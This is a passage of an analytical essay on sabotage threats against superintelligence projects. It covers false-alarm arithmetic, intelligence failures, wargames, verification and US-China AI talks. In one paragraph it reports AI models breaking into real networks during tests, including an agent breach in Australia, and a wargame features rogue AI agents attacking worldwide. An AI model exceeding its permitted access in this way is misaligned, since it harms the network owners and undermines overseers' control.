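Suppose one failure in 200 is sabotage, and investigators correctly classify 95 percent of both sabotage and ordinary failures. Among 419 failures, about two would be sabotage, and the investigators would probably catch both. But they would also blame sabotage for about 21 of the 417 ordinary failures, so only about 9 percent of the cases they flagged would actually be sabotage. If each false alarm had one chance in a thousand of leading to war, a year of such training would carry about a 13 percent risk of war.

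Repeating the investigation would help a great deal. If a second inquiry were just as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 64 percent of the cases that both flagged would be real. With a third such inquiry, 97 percent of the cases that all three flagged would be real. In practice, a second team working from the same records would probably repeat some of the first team's mistakes, and each inquiry takes time that leaders may not think they have.

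The example exaggerates one part of the problem, because no company investigates every failed chip as a possible attack. Software handled most of the Llama 3 interruptions, and Meta's engineers had to do significant manual work only three times. A false alarm serious enough to reach a head of government would more likely come from something rare and expensive, such as a fire, a long power failure, or a model that was much worse than its designers expected. Investigators would have few earlier cases to compare it with, so they could not know how often such events are sabotage or how often their own conclusions are wrong.

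The developer's leaders would have to guess how often sabotage causes failures, and a threat of sabotage would raise their guess. If they think one failure in ten is sabotage, an investigation that is 95 percent accurate will leave them about 68 percent sure that a flagged failure was an attack. If the true figure is only one in 200, about nine in ten flagged failures will not be attacks. The more believable the threat, the more likely the developer is to blame the threatener for failures it did not cause.

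If the developer then retaliates, the threatener, which has done nothing yet, sees an unprovoked attack and may respond to it. Its denials will not help much, because a guilty government would deny the sabotage too.

### Progress that looks like a breakout

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, argues that MAIM depends on the United States and China observing each other's projects accurately, and that both are likely to fail at this. American analysts might raise a false alarm if they saw China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service and concluded that it was surging ahead. They might also miss an important new model design and do nothing until it was too late.

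Part of the problem is that outsiders can see chips, computing power and data centers more easily than better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data, which Arnold thinks could matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that had needed much less infrastructure than leading American ones. Progress may also come too quickly for spies to follow, in bursts and at many sites at once. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models and several more in Europe, and he thinks Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate than American or European ones.

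Watching a rival more closely is also dangerous, because a spy who learns enough to judge the rival's progress has probably learned enough to help copy it. The developer therefore has good reason to treat the spying as hostile. Arnold also expects developers to spread false information that makes their projects look less advanced. A threatener that caught a developer doing this would have trouble believing later reassurances, even true ones.

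Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger" balance because they saw no obvious moment to attack. They expected each side to study the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and misperceptions to multiply. Mazarr finds it hard to imagine intelligence about a rival's AI that would be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

The arithmetic supports him, at least for a calm government. Suppose one suspicious project in 20 is a breakout, and the threatener's analysts judge correctly 90 percent of the time. About 32 percent of their warnings will be real. In the starting case, the threatener's expected loss from ignoring a warning then falls from 40 to about 13. For sabotage that works half the time, the highest risk of war it should accept falls from 25 percent to about 7 percent. The threatener would usually do better to wait for more evidence.

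But a government that thinks its survival is at stake may fear a missed breakout much more than a false alarm. Its analysts could lower their standards of evidence until they caught 99 percent of breakouts but also flagged 30 percent of ordinary projects. Only about 15 percent of their warnings would then be real.

Arnold also describes a "preemptive spiral", in which each side expects the other to attack once it suspects a breakout, and so decides to attack first. Vulnerable missiles created this danger in the Cold War because a state could remove the threat to itself by destroying them. Attacking data centers, however, leaves the rival's bombers and hackers free to attack the state's own project. To protect its project, the state would have to attack the rival's armed forces, which is a much larger step. The spiral is more plausible for cyber operations, since a state may lose its access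 to the rival's systems at any time and so prefer to use it early.

Analysts disagree about whether a slow transition would make such mistakes more or less dangerous. In her chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps attributes the danger largely to the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, and argues that developing it faster could make the rivalry more stable. Mazarr expects gradual progress to calm both sides, because no single step would give either one dominance. Both may be partly right, since in a slow transition each mistake would probably matter less, but governments would have more time to make mistakes.

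### How much of this MAIM would cause

Hendrycks and Khoja blame such dangers on the race for superintelligence itself. They think MAIM would reduce the dangers, partly by giving each side ways to check the other's projects.

This answers Arnold's example of the chip stockpile well, since analysts could misread a stockpile in any race. It works less well for the developer's false alarms, because a government that has heard its rival threaten sabotage has more reason to suspect it. That alone can raise its suspicion from 9 percent to 68 percent. A state that has made a public threat would also be more embarrassed to ignore a warning that later proves true. MAIM's checks could reduce both kinds of mistake by giving each side better evidence, but states can make threats much sooner than they can agree on inspections.

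### A Chinese ship and a breach in Australia

In spring 2026, a mistaken intelligence report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a CNN investigation (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), the report circulated in the American military during the war with Iran and claimed that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program.

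*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarizes the account of CNN's four unnamed sources. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write this up as a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were already in the air, and armed personnel were preparing to board, when officials looked more closely at the evidence and stopped the operation.

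The military has not confirmed the story. The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Central Command, which runs American forces in the region, did not immediately comment. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying.

One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026) goes further in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* and treats the episode as one that could have led to human extinction. Both judgments seem too strong. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed it for weeks, and an inspection in a Saudi port found none. China was furious and demanded an apology, but there was no fighting. An armed boarding in the middle of a regional war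 would have been more dangerous, especially if somebody had died, but several more things would have had to go wrong before it led to a nuclear exchange.

The error would be harder to catch if the report concerned an AI project. Officials could have checked the claim about the ship against the intelligence behind it and, if they were still unsure, had someone look in the hold. No comparable inspection would settle whether a rival had fully automated its research. Analysts would probably use AI tools for this question too, because they would have an enormous amount of technical material to read.

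The standard format seems to have made the ship report look like ordinary intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a related problem called automation bias, in which people who are overconfident in a machine stop looking for its mistakes. According to the article, this will probably be worst early on, when a technology's reputation is better than its performance. Later, people may instead distrust a system that has become reliable. In 1983 a Soviet officer correctly dismissed a computer's warning of an American missile attack, but a successor who trusted the machine more might believe a similar false alarm.

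Engineers who build an AI system to detect missile attacks have to train it on simulations, because there are so few real nuclear attacks to learn from. A system for detecting breakouts would have the same weakness, since no breakout has ever happened.

The article also gives reasons for optimism: armed forces test their equipment and want it to work, leaders want to keep control over any decision to escalate, and states that trust their second-strike forces are likely to take fewer dangerous risks with AI. The last reason is less reassuring in a dispute over superintelligence, where a state may be threatening sabotage because it has begun to doubt that its second-strike force will survive.

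AI models have also broken into real networks during tests. Biddle's examples include an OpenAI breach in Australia, which The New York Times reported in September.

Australia is an American ally with little reason to suspect an attack. If an agent from the same company had broken into a Chinese government network during a dispute over AI, Chinese investigators might have traced it to the right company and still wrongly concluded that the American government had ordered it. More accurate attribution would not have corrected this mistake, because the investigators would have been wrong only about the intention. If the company had kept quiet about the breach at first, the true explanation would have sounded like an excuse.

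The Chinese response to the ship story was mild, at least in public. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times, quotes Shen Yi of Fudan University calling for ways to keep technical failures from growing into security crises. But he was commenting months later, and the boarding never happened, so his remarks are little evidence of how China's leaders would have reacted at the time if it had.

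### How American participants reacted in RAND's exercises

RAND has studied confusion over who is behind an attack in exercises where participants play the American president's senior national security advisers. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), the advisers face a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Over four runs, they favored very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. A government that had just retaliated against China, for example, could hardly ask for China's help in shutting down the agents.

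The participants wanted to be able to identify the attacker quickly, but many thought current capabilities would not be enough to do so after an attack of this kind. They asked for faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed plan prepared before the crisis.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise about a possible breakout. In the scenario, American intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company tells the government that it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI, and asks for support. Participants had to judge whether these technical claims were true, and how much time they had left depended partly on what each of them meant by AGI.

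Some participants favored more aggressive responses that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about safety preferred an understanding with China, even if it reduced the American lead somewhat. An aggressive response would be the more dangerous choice after a false alarm, because a government in a hurry is likely to skip the kind of second look that stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship.

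These exercises suggest that well-informed people looking at the same events could recommend actions that would be disastrous if their first guess about the cause was wrong. The exercises cannot show how often such mistakes would lead to war, because there were only ten runs and participants advised only the American side.

### Adding the risk of war to the risk of an accident

A threatener that fears losing control of AI wants its threat to prevent an accident, but the threat also creates a risk of war. Let a be the chance of an AI accident if nobody makes a threat. If the threatener makes one, a share s of rivals carries on regardless, and war follows with probability q. If there is no war, those rivals have an accident with probability b, which may be higher than a because fear of sabotage can shorten safety work. The threat lowers the total chance of disaster only if

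s[q + (1 − q)b] < a.

If q is 35 percent, a is 10 percent and b is 15 percent, a rival that carries on has about a 45 percent chance of one disaster or the other. The threat therefore reduces the total risk only if fewer than about 22 percent of rivals carry on.

In the starting case, 60 percent do. Everyone's chance of disaster then rises from 10 to about 27 percent, but the threatener still gains by making the threat, since its average loss falls from 40 to about 37. It gains because it counts the rival's success as a loss even when the AI works safely.

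The largest acceptable share of defiant rivals depends heavily on the other numbers, all of which are invented.

| Case | q | a | b | Largest share that can carry on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 35% | 10% | 15% | 22% |
| The threat makes developers more careful | 35% | 10% | 5% | 26% |
| War is less likely | 5% | 10% | 15% | 52% |
| The AI is more dangerous | 35% | 30% | 40% | 49% |

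Making developers more careful hardly changes the result, because most of the danger comes from war. Reducing the risk of war changes the result much more, but it also makes the threat easier to ignore, so more rivals would probably continue their projects.

In the calculation, a war and an AI accident are equally bad. If an accident were five times as bad as a war, the threat would reduce expected harm as long as fewer than about 60 percent of rivals carried on despite it. If a war were twice as bad as an accident, the limit would be about 13 percent. People who think uncontrolled AI could kill everyone will therefore accept threats that others would find reckless, even if both groups agree on all the probabilities.

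It also assumes that a rival that stops faces no risk of war. Suppose false alarms create a 5 percent chance of war even with a rival that has stopped, perhaps because the threatener wrongly believes that the project is continuing in secret. The limit on the share of rivals that defy the threat then falls from 22 to about 13 percent. If the chance is 10 percent or more, the threat increases the total risk even if every rival complies. False alarms also give the developer less reason to stop. In the starting case, a 5 percent chance of war after stopping raises the risk needed to make the developer stop from 30 to 33.5 percent.

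Hendrycks and Khoja could fairly object that the comparison assumes no risk of war without the threat. If the race itself carried a 10 percent chance of war, the total risk without a threat would be 19 percent instead of 10, and the limit would rise to about 35 percent, even with the 5 percent risk from false alarms. So their argument that the race causes most of the danger matters a great deal, but nobody has a good way to measure how much of the danger would exist anyway.

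The last assumption is that the threatener is not building superintelligence itself. Under MAIM, both countries would probably threaten each other's projects while continuing their own. If the threatener's own project has a fixed 10 percent chance of an accident, the limit stays at 22 percent, but the total risk cannot fall below 10 percent. If the confrontation makes the threatener hurry and raises its own accident risk from 10 to 13 percent, the limit drops to about 15 percent.

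## What measures against escalation do to the threat

Governments could take steps to make sabotage, or a false alarm about it, less likely to lead to war. But a threat that leaves something to chance works through the danger of war, so steps that reduce the danger also reduce the pressure on the rival. They may still help a threatener that relies on denial, because an attack is easier to threaten when it is unlikely to start a war.

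Whether a safety measure strengthens or weakens the threat depends on how likely an attack was to start a war beforehand. In the starting case, the threat of sabotage with an even chance of ruining the project stops the developer if the sabotage carries at least an 18 percent risk of war, but the threatener will order it only if the risk is below 25 percent. At a 40 percent risk, the threat fails because nobody believes the threatener would carry it out. Measures that halve the risk to 20 percent make the threat work. If further measures halve it again, to 10 percent, the threatener would be willing to attack, but the developer would continue anyway. To stop the developer at that risk, the sabotage would need about a 74 percent chance of success.

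Making each attack less likely to start a war can also lead to more attacks, because fewer rivals are deterred. Suppose 60 percent of rivals defy every threat, and the rest back down when an attack carries a 20 percent risk of war but not when it carries a 10 percent risk. At 20 percent, the threatener attacks only the defiant rivals, and the overall chance of war is 12 percent. At 10 percent, the threatener attacks every rival, and the overall chance is 10 percent. Halving the risk of each attack therefore reduces the overall risk by only a sixth. If 40 percent of rivals were defiant, the same change would raise the overall chance of war from 8 to 10 percent.

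### Six measures

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend all the measures in the table except hotlines, which are an older idea. The ratings are rough judgments.

| Measure | Chance that sabotage leads to war | Pressure on the developer | Threatener's willingness to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published escalation ladder | Lower, if both sides read it the same way | Less fear of sudden war, more belief in the harsher steps | Higher for the mild steps |
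| Data centers far from cities | Lower, because fewer people would die | Less fear of war, more fear of losing the site | Higher |
| Limits on hardening | Lower, because mild sabotage keeps working | More, through denial | Higher |
| Crisis hotline | Lower, if both sides use it and believe it | Less fear of confusion, but clearer demands | Slightly higher |
| Inspection | Lower, because there are fewer false alarms | More, because stopping brings safety | Higher against a real breakout, lower otherwise |
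| Joint off-switch | Very low | Almost entirely through denial | High |

If the threatener publishes its escalation ladder, a developer that loses a training run to a cyberattack knows that missiles are probably not coming, so its generals have less reason to rush. But the developer also knows roughly how much it can get away with. If the next step is another cyberattack, a developer that can survive one may plan for it. The ladder covers only the threatener's moves, while the chance of war depends just as much on how the developer retaliates. A developer whose best protection is the threatener's fear of escalation has little reason to publish its own ladder.

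The case for remote data centers draws on the Cold War practice of putting missile silos far from cities. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller lists the opposite practice, placing assets near civilians, as a way for a state to make its threats of retaliation more believable, because escalation then looks likelier if someone attacks those assets. If moving a data center away from a city cut the risk of war from 40 to 20 percent, the developer would have turned a rival's empty threat against it into one that works. Few governments would admit to using their citizens as shields, but a developer could say it built near a city for access to workers and power lines.

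Limits on hardening let the threatener rely on cyber operations instead of missiles. Mueller doubts that the United States could easily make its AI industry vulnerable enough to reassure a rival, because the industry is large, redundant, and mostly privately owned. He also notes that deterrence by denial works only if attacking has some downside for the attacker. If an attempt has almost no downside, a rival has little reason not to try, even when it will probably fail. Poorly defended projects could therefore face constant intrusions, and the developer might misread any one of them.

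A hotline allows a government to explain that a breach was an accident before the other side retaliates. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when their leaders' messages had taken hours to arrive. The threatener can also use a hotline to state its demand and say what it will do if the developer complies, as Robert Kennedy did through the Soviet ambassador during that crisis. But a government that wants its rival to stay worried can refuse to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

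Inspection may be the only measure on the list that can both lower the chance of war and make Schelling's threat work better. It reduces false alarms without making a confrontation over a real breakout less frightening. But inspectors also learn where the project is weak.

A joint off-switch would let either government halt a project without attacking anything. If it worked every time, the developer would gain nothing by carrying on, so the threatener would not need to create any risk of war. But two governments that trusted each other enough to rely on the switch would probably have little need to threaten each other. The developer would have to trust its rival not to use the switch in a dispute over something else, such as Taiwan, and the threatener would have to trust that the developer had no second project without a switch.

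### Why the threatener has to believe the developer

A developer that stops but is not believed has given up its project and may be attacked anyway. Let d be the chance that the threatener makes this mistake and treats the developer as if it had carried on. Stopping then carries a risk of war of dq instead of zero, and the developer should stop only if

q ≥ V / (V + (1 − d)D).

In the starting case, the risk needed to make the developer stop is 30 percent if the threatener never makes this mistake, about 35 percent if it does so a fifth of the time, and 46 percent if it does so half the time. If the threatener never believes the developer, the developer has no reason to stop at any risk short of certain war.

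The threatener can also make the opposite mistake and miss a project that continues in secret. Suppose the risk of war is 35 percent and the threatener disbelieves one honest developer in ten. The threat then works only if the threatener catches at least 93 percent of cheats.

Even a developer that can prove it has stopped needs to know that the threatener will leave it alone afterward. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his nuclear and chemical weapons programs in 2003 and let inspectors in. Eight years later, NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. The political scientist Reid Pauly, whom Mueller cites, describes an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps that make a threat more believable make the promise to hold back less believable. A government that has put its bombers on alert and planted malware in a rival's power grid will find it hard to convince that rival that it will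 hold back.

### What governments could check today

Chips and buildings are the easiest things to check. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare any training run above a set amount of computing. Large data centers and their power supplies are visible, and an agreement could require operators to hand over usage records. Chips could also use cryptography to confirm what kind of work they had done without revealing its details. Hendrycks and Khoja add checks on chips' locations and AI-assisted inspections of data centers. In September 2025 they described early research on such methods as promising.

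With these methods, a developer could probably prove that it had shut down a known data center, but not that it had given up on superintelligence. It could still improve its algorithms or split a training run among several companies or countries. Models can also gain abilities by using more computing power to answer a question, without any new training run, so a limit on training would miss much of fully automated AI research. And if inspectors discover a forbidden run after the developer has copied the finished model, they cannot reverse what the run produced.

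Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another chapter for Kreps and colleagues, are more pessimistic. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses look alike and are so widespread that nobody can check compliance with a limit without learning other secrets. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's conventional forces, but one checking an AI model might have to see its algorithms, its training data and what the state uses it for. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that keeps military AI recognizably different from civilian AI, for instance by running the two on separate hardware. This might help limit AI weapons, but a threatener that fears superintelligence would also fear a civilian superintelligence.

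Daley puts large computing clusters between missile silos, which are easy to see and have no civilian use, and biotechnology, which is hard to tell apart from ordinary industry. He expects worries about spying and doubts about compliance to make each other worse. A state that worries about spying restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves doubts about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use those doubts to demand stricter checks, and these increase the worry about spying. Better AI can add to the problem, because the tools that detect a forbidden training run can also be used to infer a company's research schedule from its records.

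Governments have faced a similar problem before. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept. The negotiators never agreed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

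He proposes that the inspected state should be able to check exactly what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced unwanted disclosure in six narrow verification tasks, but he considers it conjecture that this would work against a hostile state. He also wants technical experts to test methods together before governments negotiate. Scientists did this for the later ban on all nuclear tests, but it took them two decades, far longer than AI companies expect to take to automate their research.

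### Proposals that give up the threat

If compliance is this hard to prove, governments may do better to stop demanding it. Mueller describes three ways a developer can avert a preventive attack. The first is denial, but the developer has to pay for protection in advance, and an attacker can still choose whatever weak point remains. The second is to threaten punishment, which may cost less but is harder to believe. The third is to make peace more attractive through openness, shared technology or trade. Mueller recalls that Japan went to war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in the AI race might feel the same way.

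These approaches can conflict. A developer cannot fully protect its project while leaving it exposed to reassure a rival, and sharing technology may make the rival better at attacking. Mueller therefore favors measures that help in one respect without doing much harm in another, such as spare capacity and better tools for tracing attacks. He also advises the leading state not to exaggerate the military value of AGI. He admits that the American government has little control over such claims, because AI companies are more prominent in the discussion and want to attract investors.

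Mazarr calls his alternative to MAIM "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also learn as much as it could about Chinese progress and keep investing in AI so that it did not fall far behind. The most important part is resilience across society, which includes much better cybersecurity, disaster recovery plans, work on keeping AI under control, and protection for data centers. Mazarr concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. Resilience partly makes up for this, because a promise not to attack is easier to believe when an attack would probably fail.

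Frelinger and Mueller call their strategy "AGI Rideout", which echoes the nuclear strategists' term for surviving an attack and still being able to respond. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, develop ways to counter whatever AI-enabled forces its rivals build, and try to leave American leaders with as many options as possible once advanced AI exists.

Both proposals reduce L, what a state loses if its rival succeeds. In an earlier example, reducing L from 40 to 10 cuts the risk of war the state will accept from 25 to about 5 percent, so its rival has less reason to fear an attack.

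The proposals do much less about the danger that a rival loses control of its AI. Resilience might limit the damage from a moderately capable rogue system, but probably not from one far more capable than people. Mazarr's case also depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. If one country made a sudden leap, the other would already have given up its threats, and its defenses might not be good enough.

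### Whether an agreement needs force behind it

Hendrycks and colleagues, who support MAIM, reply that treaties fail unless they are backed by the threat of force. Hendrycks and Khoja make a narrower claim in its defense, that wary rivals would not accept a halt without a reliable way to detect violations and deny the violator its gains. They add that states will not hurry to adopt verification without a strong reason, and that deterrence could give them one.

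The history of arms control supports only part of this. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly ran an enormous weapons program, so detection matters. But the Soviet Union also built a radar in Siberia that violated the 1972 treaty on missile defense. American satellites found it, the United States protested for years, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and agreed to tear the radar down without being attacked. The main penalty for breaking that treaty was that the other side could stop complying too.

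That kind of penalty works only if there is time to apply it. Suppose a cheater would lose 20 if an AI agreement ended, and gains 3 from each month of undetected cheating. Cheating is a net loss if the other side finds out within six months. But if the cheater could finish a superintelligence in four months and then no longer cared about the agreement, the other side would have to stop the project directly. The supporters' reply is therefore strong if the advantage from AI is sudden and decisive, and weak if Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual.

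States could also use force to enforce an agreement rather than as a substitute for one. MIRI discusses a 2023 article by its cofounder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. He also wanted its nuclear-armed members to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs, which is close to Schelling's threat. Under such an agreement, states would settle the threshold beforehand, and inspectors could confirm that a state had complied. But a strike on a nuclear-armed violator would be no safer than it would be without the agreement, so the violator might still not believe the threat.

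Some critics oppose any agreement. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, begin by observing that AI could greatly increase a state's power, which is why the United States and China are investing so much in it. Daley accepts that a state expecting a lasting monopoly would have no reason to warn its rival about its training runs. He thinks an agreement is most plausible when neither side is sure its lead will last.

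### What the United States and China have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have begun talking about AI, even though neither has publicly threatened to sabotage the other's projects. They discussed it at President Trump's summit with President Xi in China on May 13 to 15, 2026. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that Bessent did not think there would be talks if China were ahead, which fits Daley's view that the state that is behind has more to gain from talks.

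*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommended keeping the talks narrow, with technical experts and senior officials exchanging good practices on cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI, but not discussing export controls.

During Xi's visit to the United States in September, the governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they would speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China called them the "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general, so the American name does not show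 that the talks focus on superintelligence.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on November 17 that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel, what counted as an incident, or what should happen after an alert. A call could still prevent retaliation after an accident like the breach in Australia. But without agreed rules on what to report, a government that received no call could not tell whether its rival was hiding an attack or considered the incident too minor to report.

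Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The article also reports that the United States had tightened its limits on AI chip exports to China just before the meeting. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

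The next day, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The new agreement is broader than Xi's 2024 understanding with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also hard to check, since an outsider cannot see whether an officer weighed a computer's advice or just approved it.

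These talks show that governments can start discussing AI risks without the pressure of sabotage threats. But, as Hendrycks and Khoja would expect, China and the United States have not announced any limit on what either may build or any right to inspect the other's projects. If either country stopped a project, it would still have no agreed way to prove that to the other.
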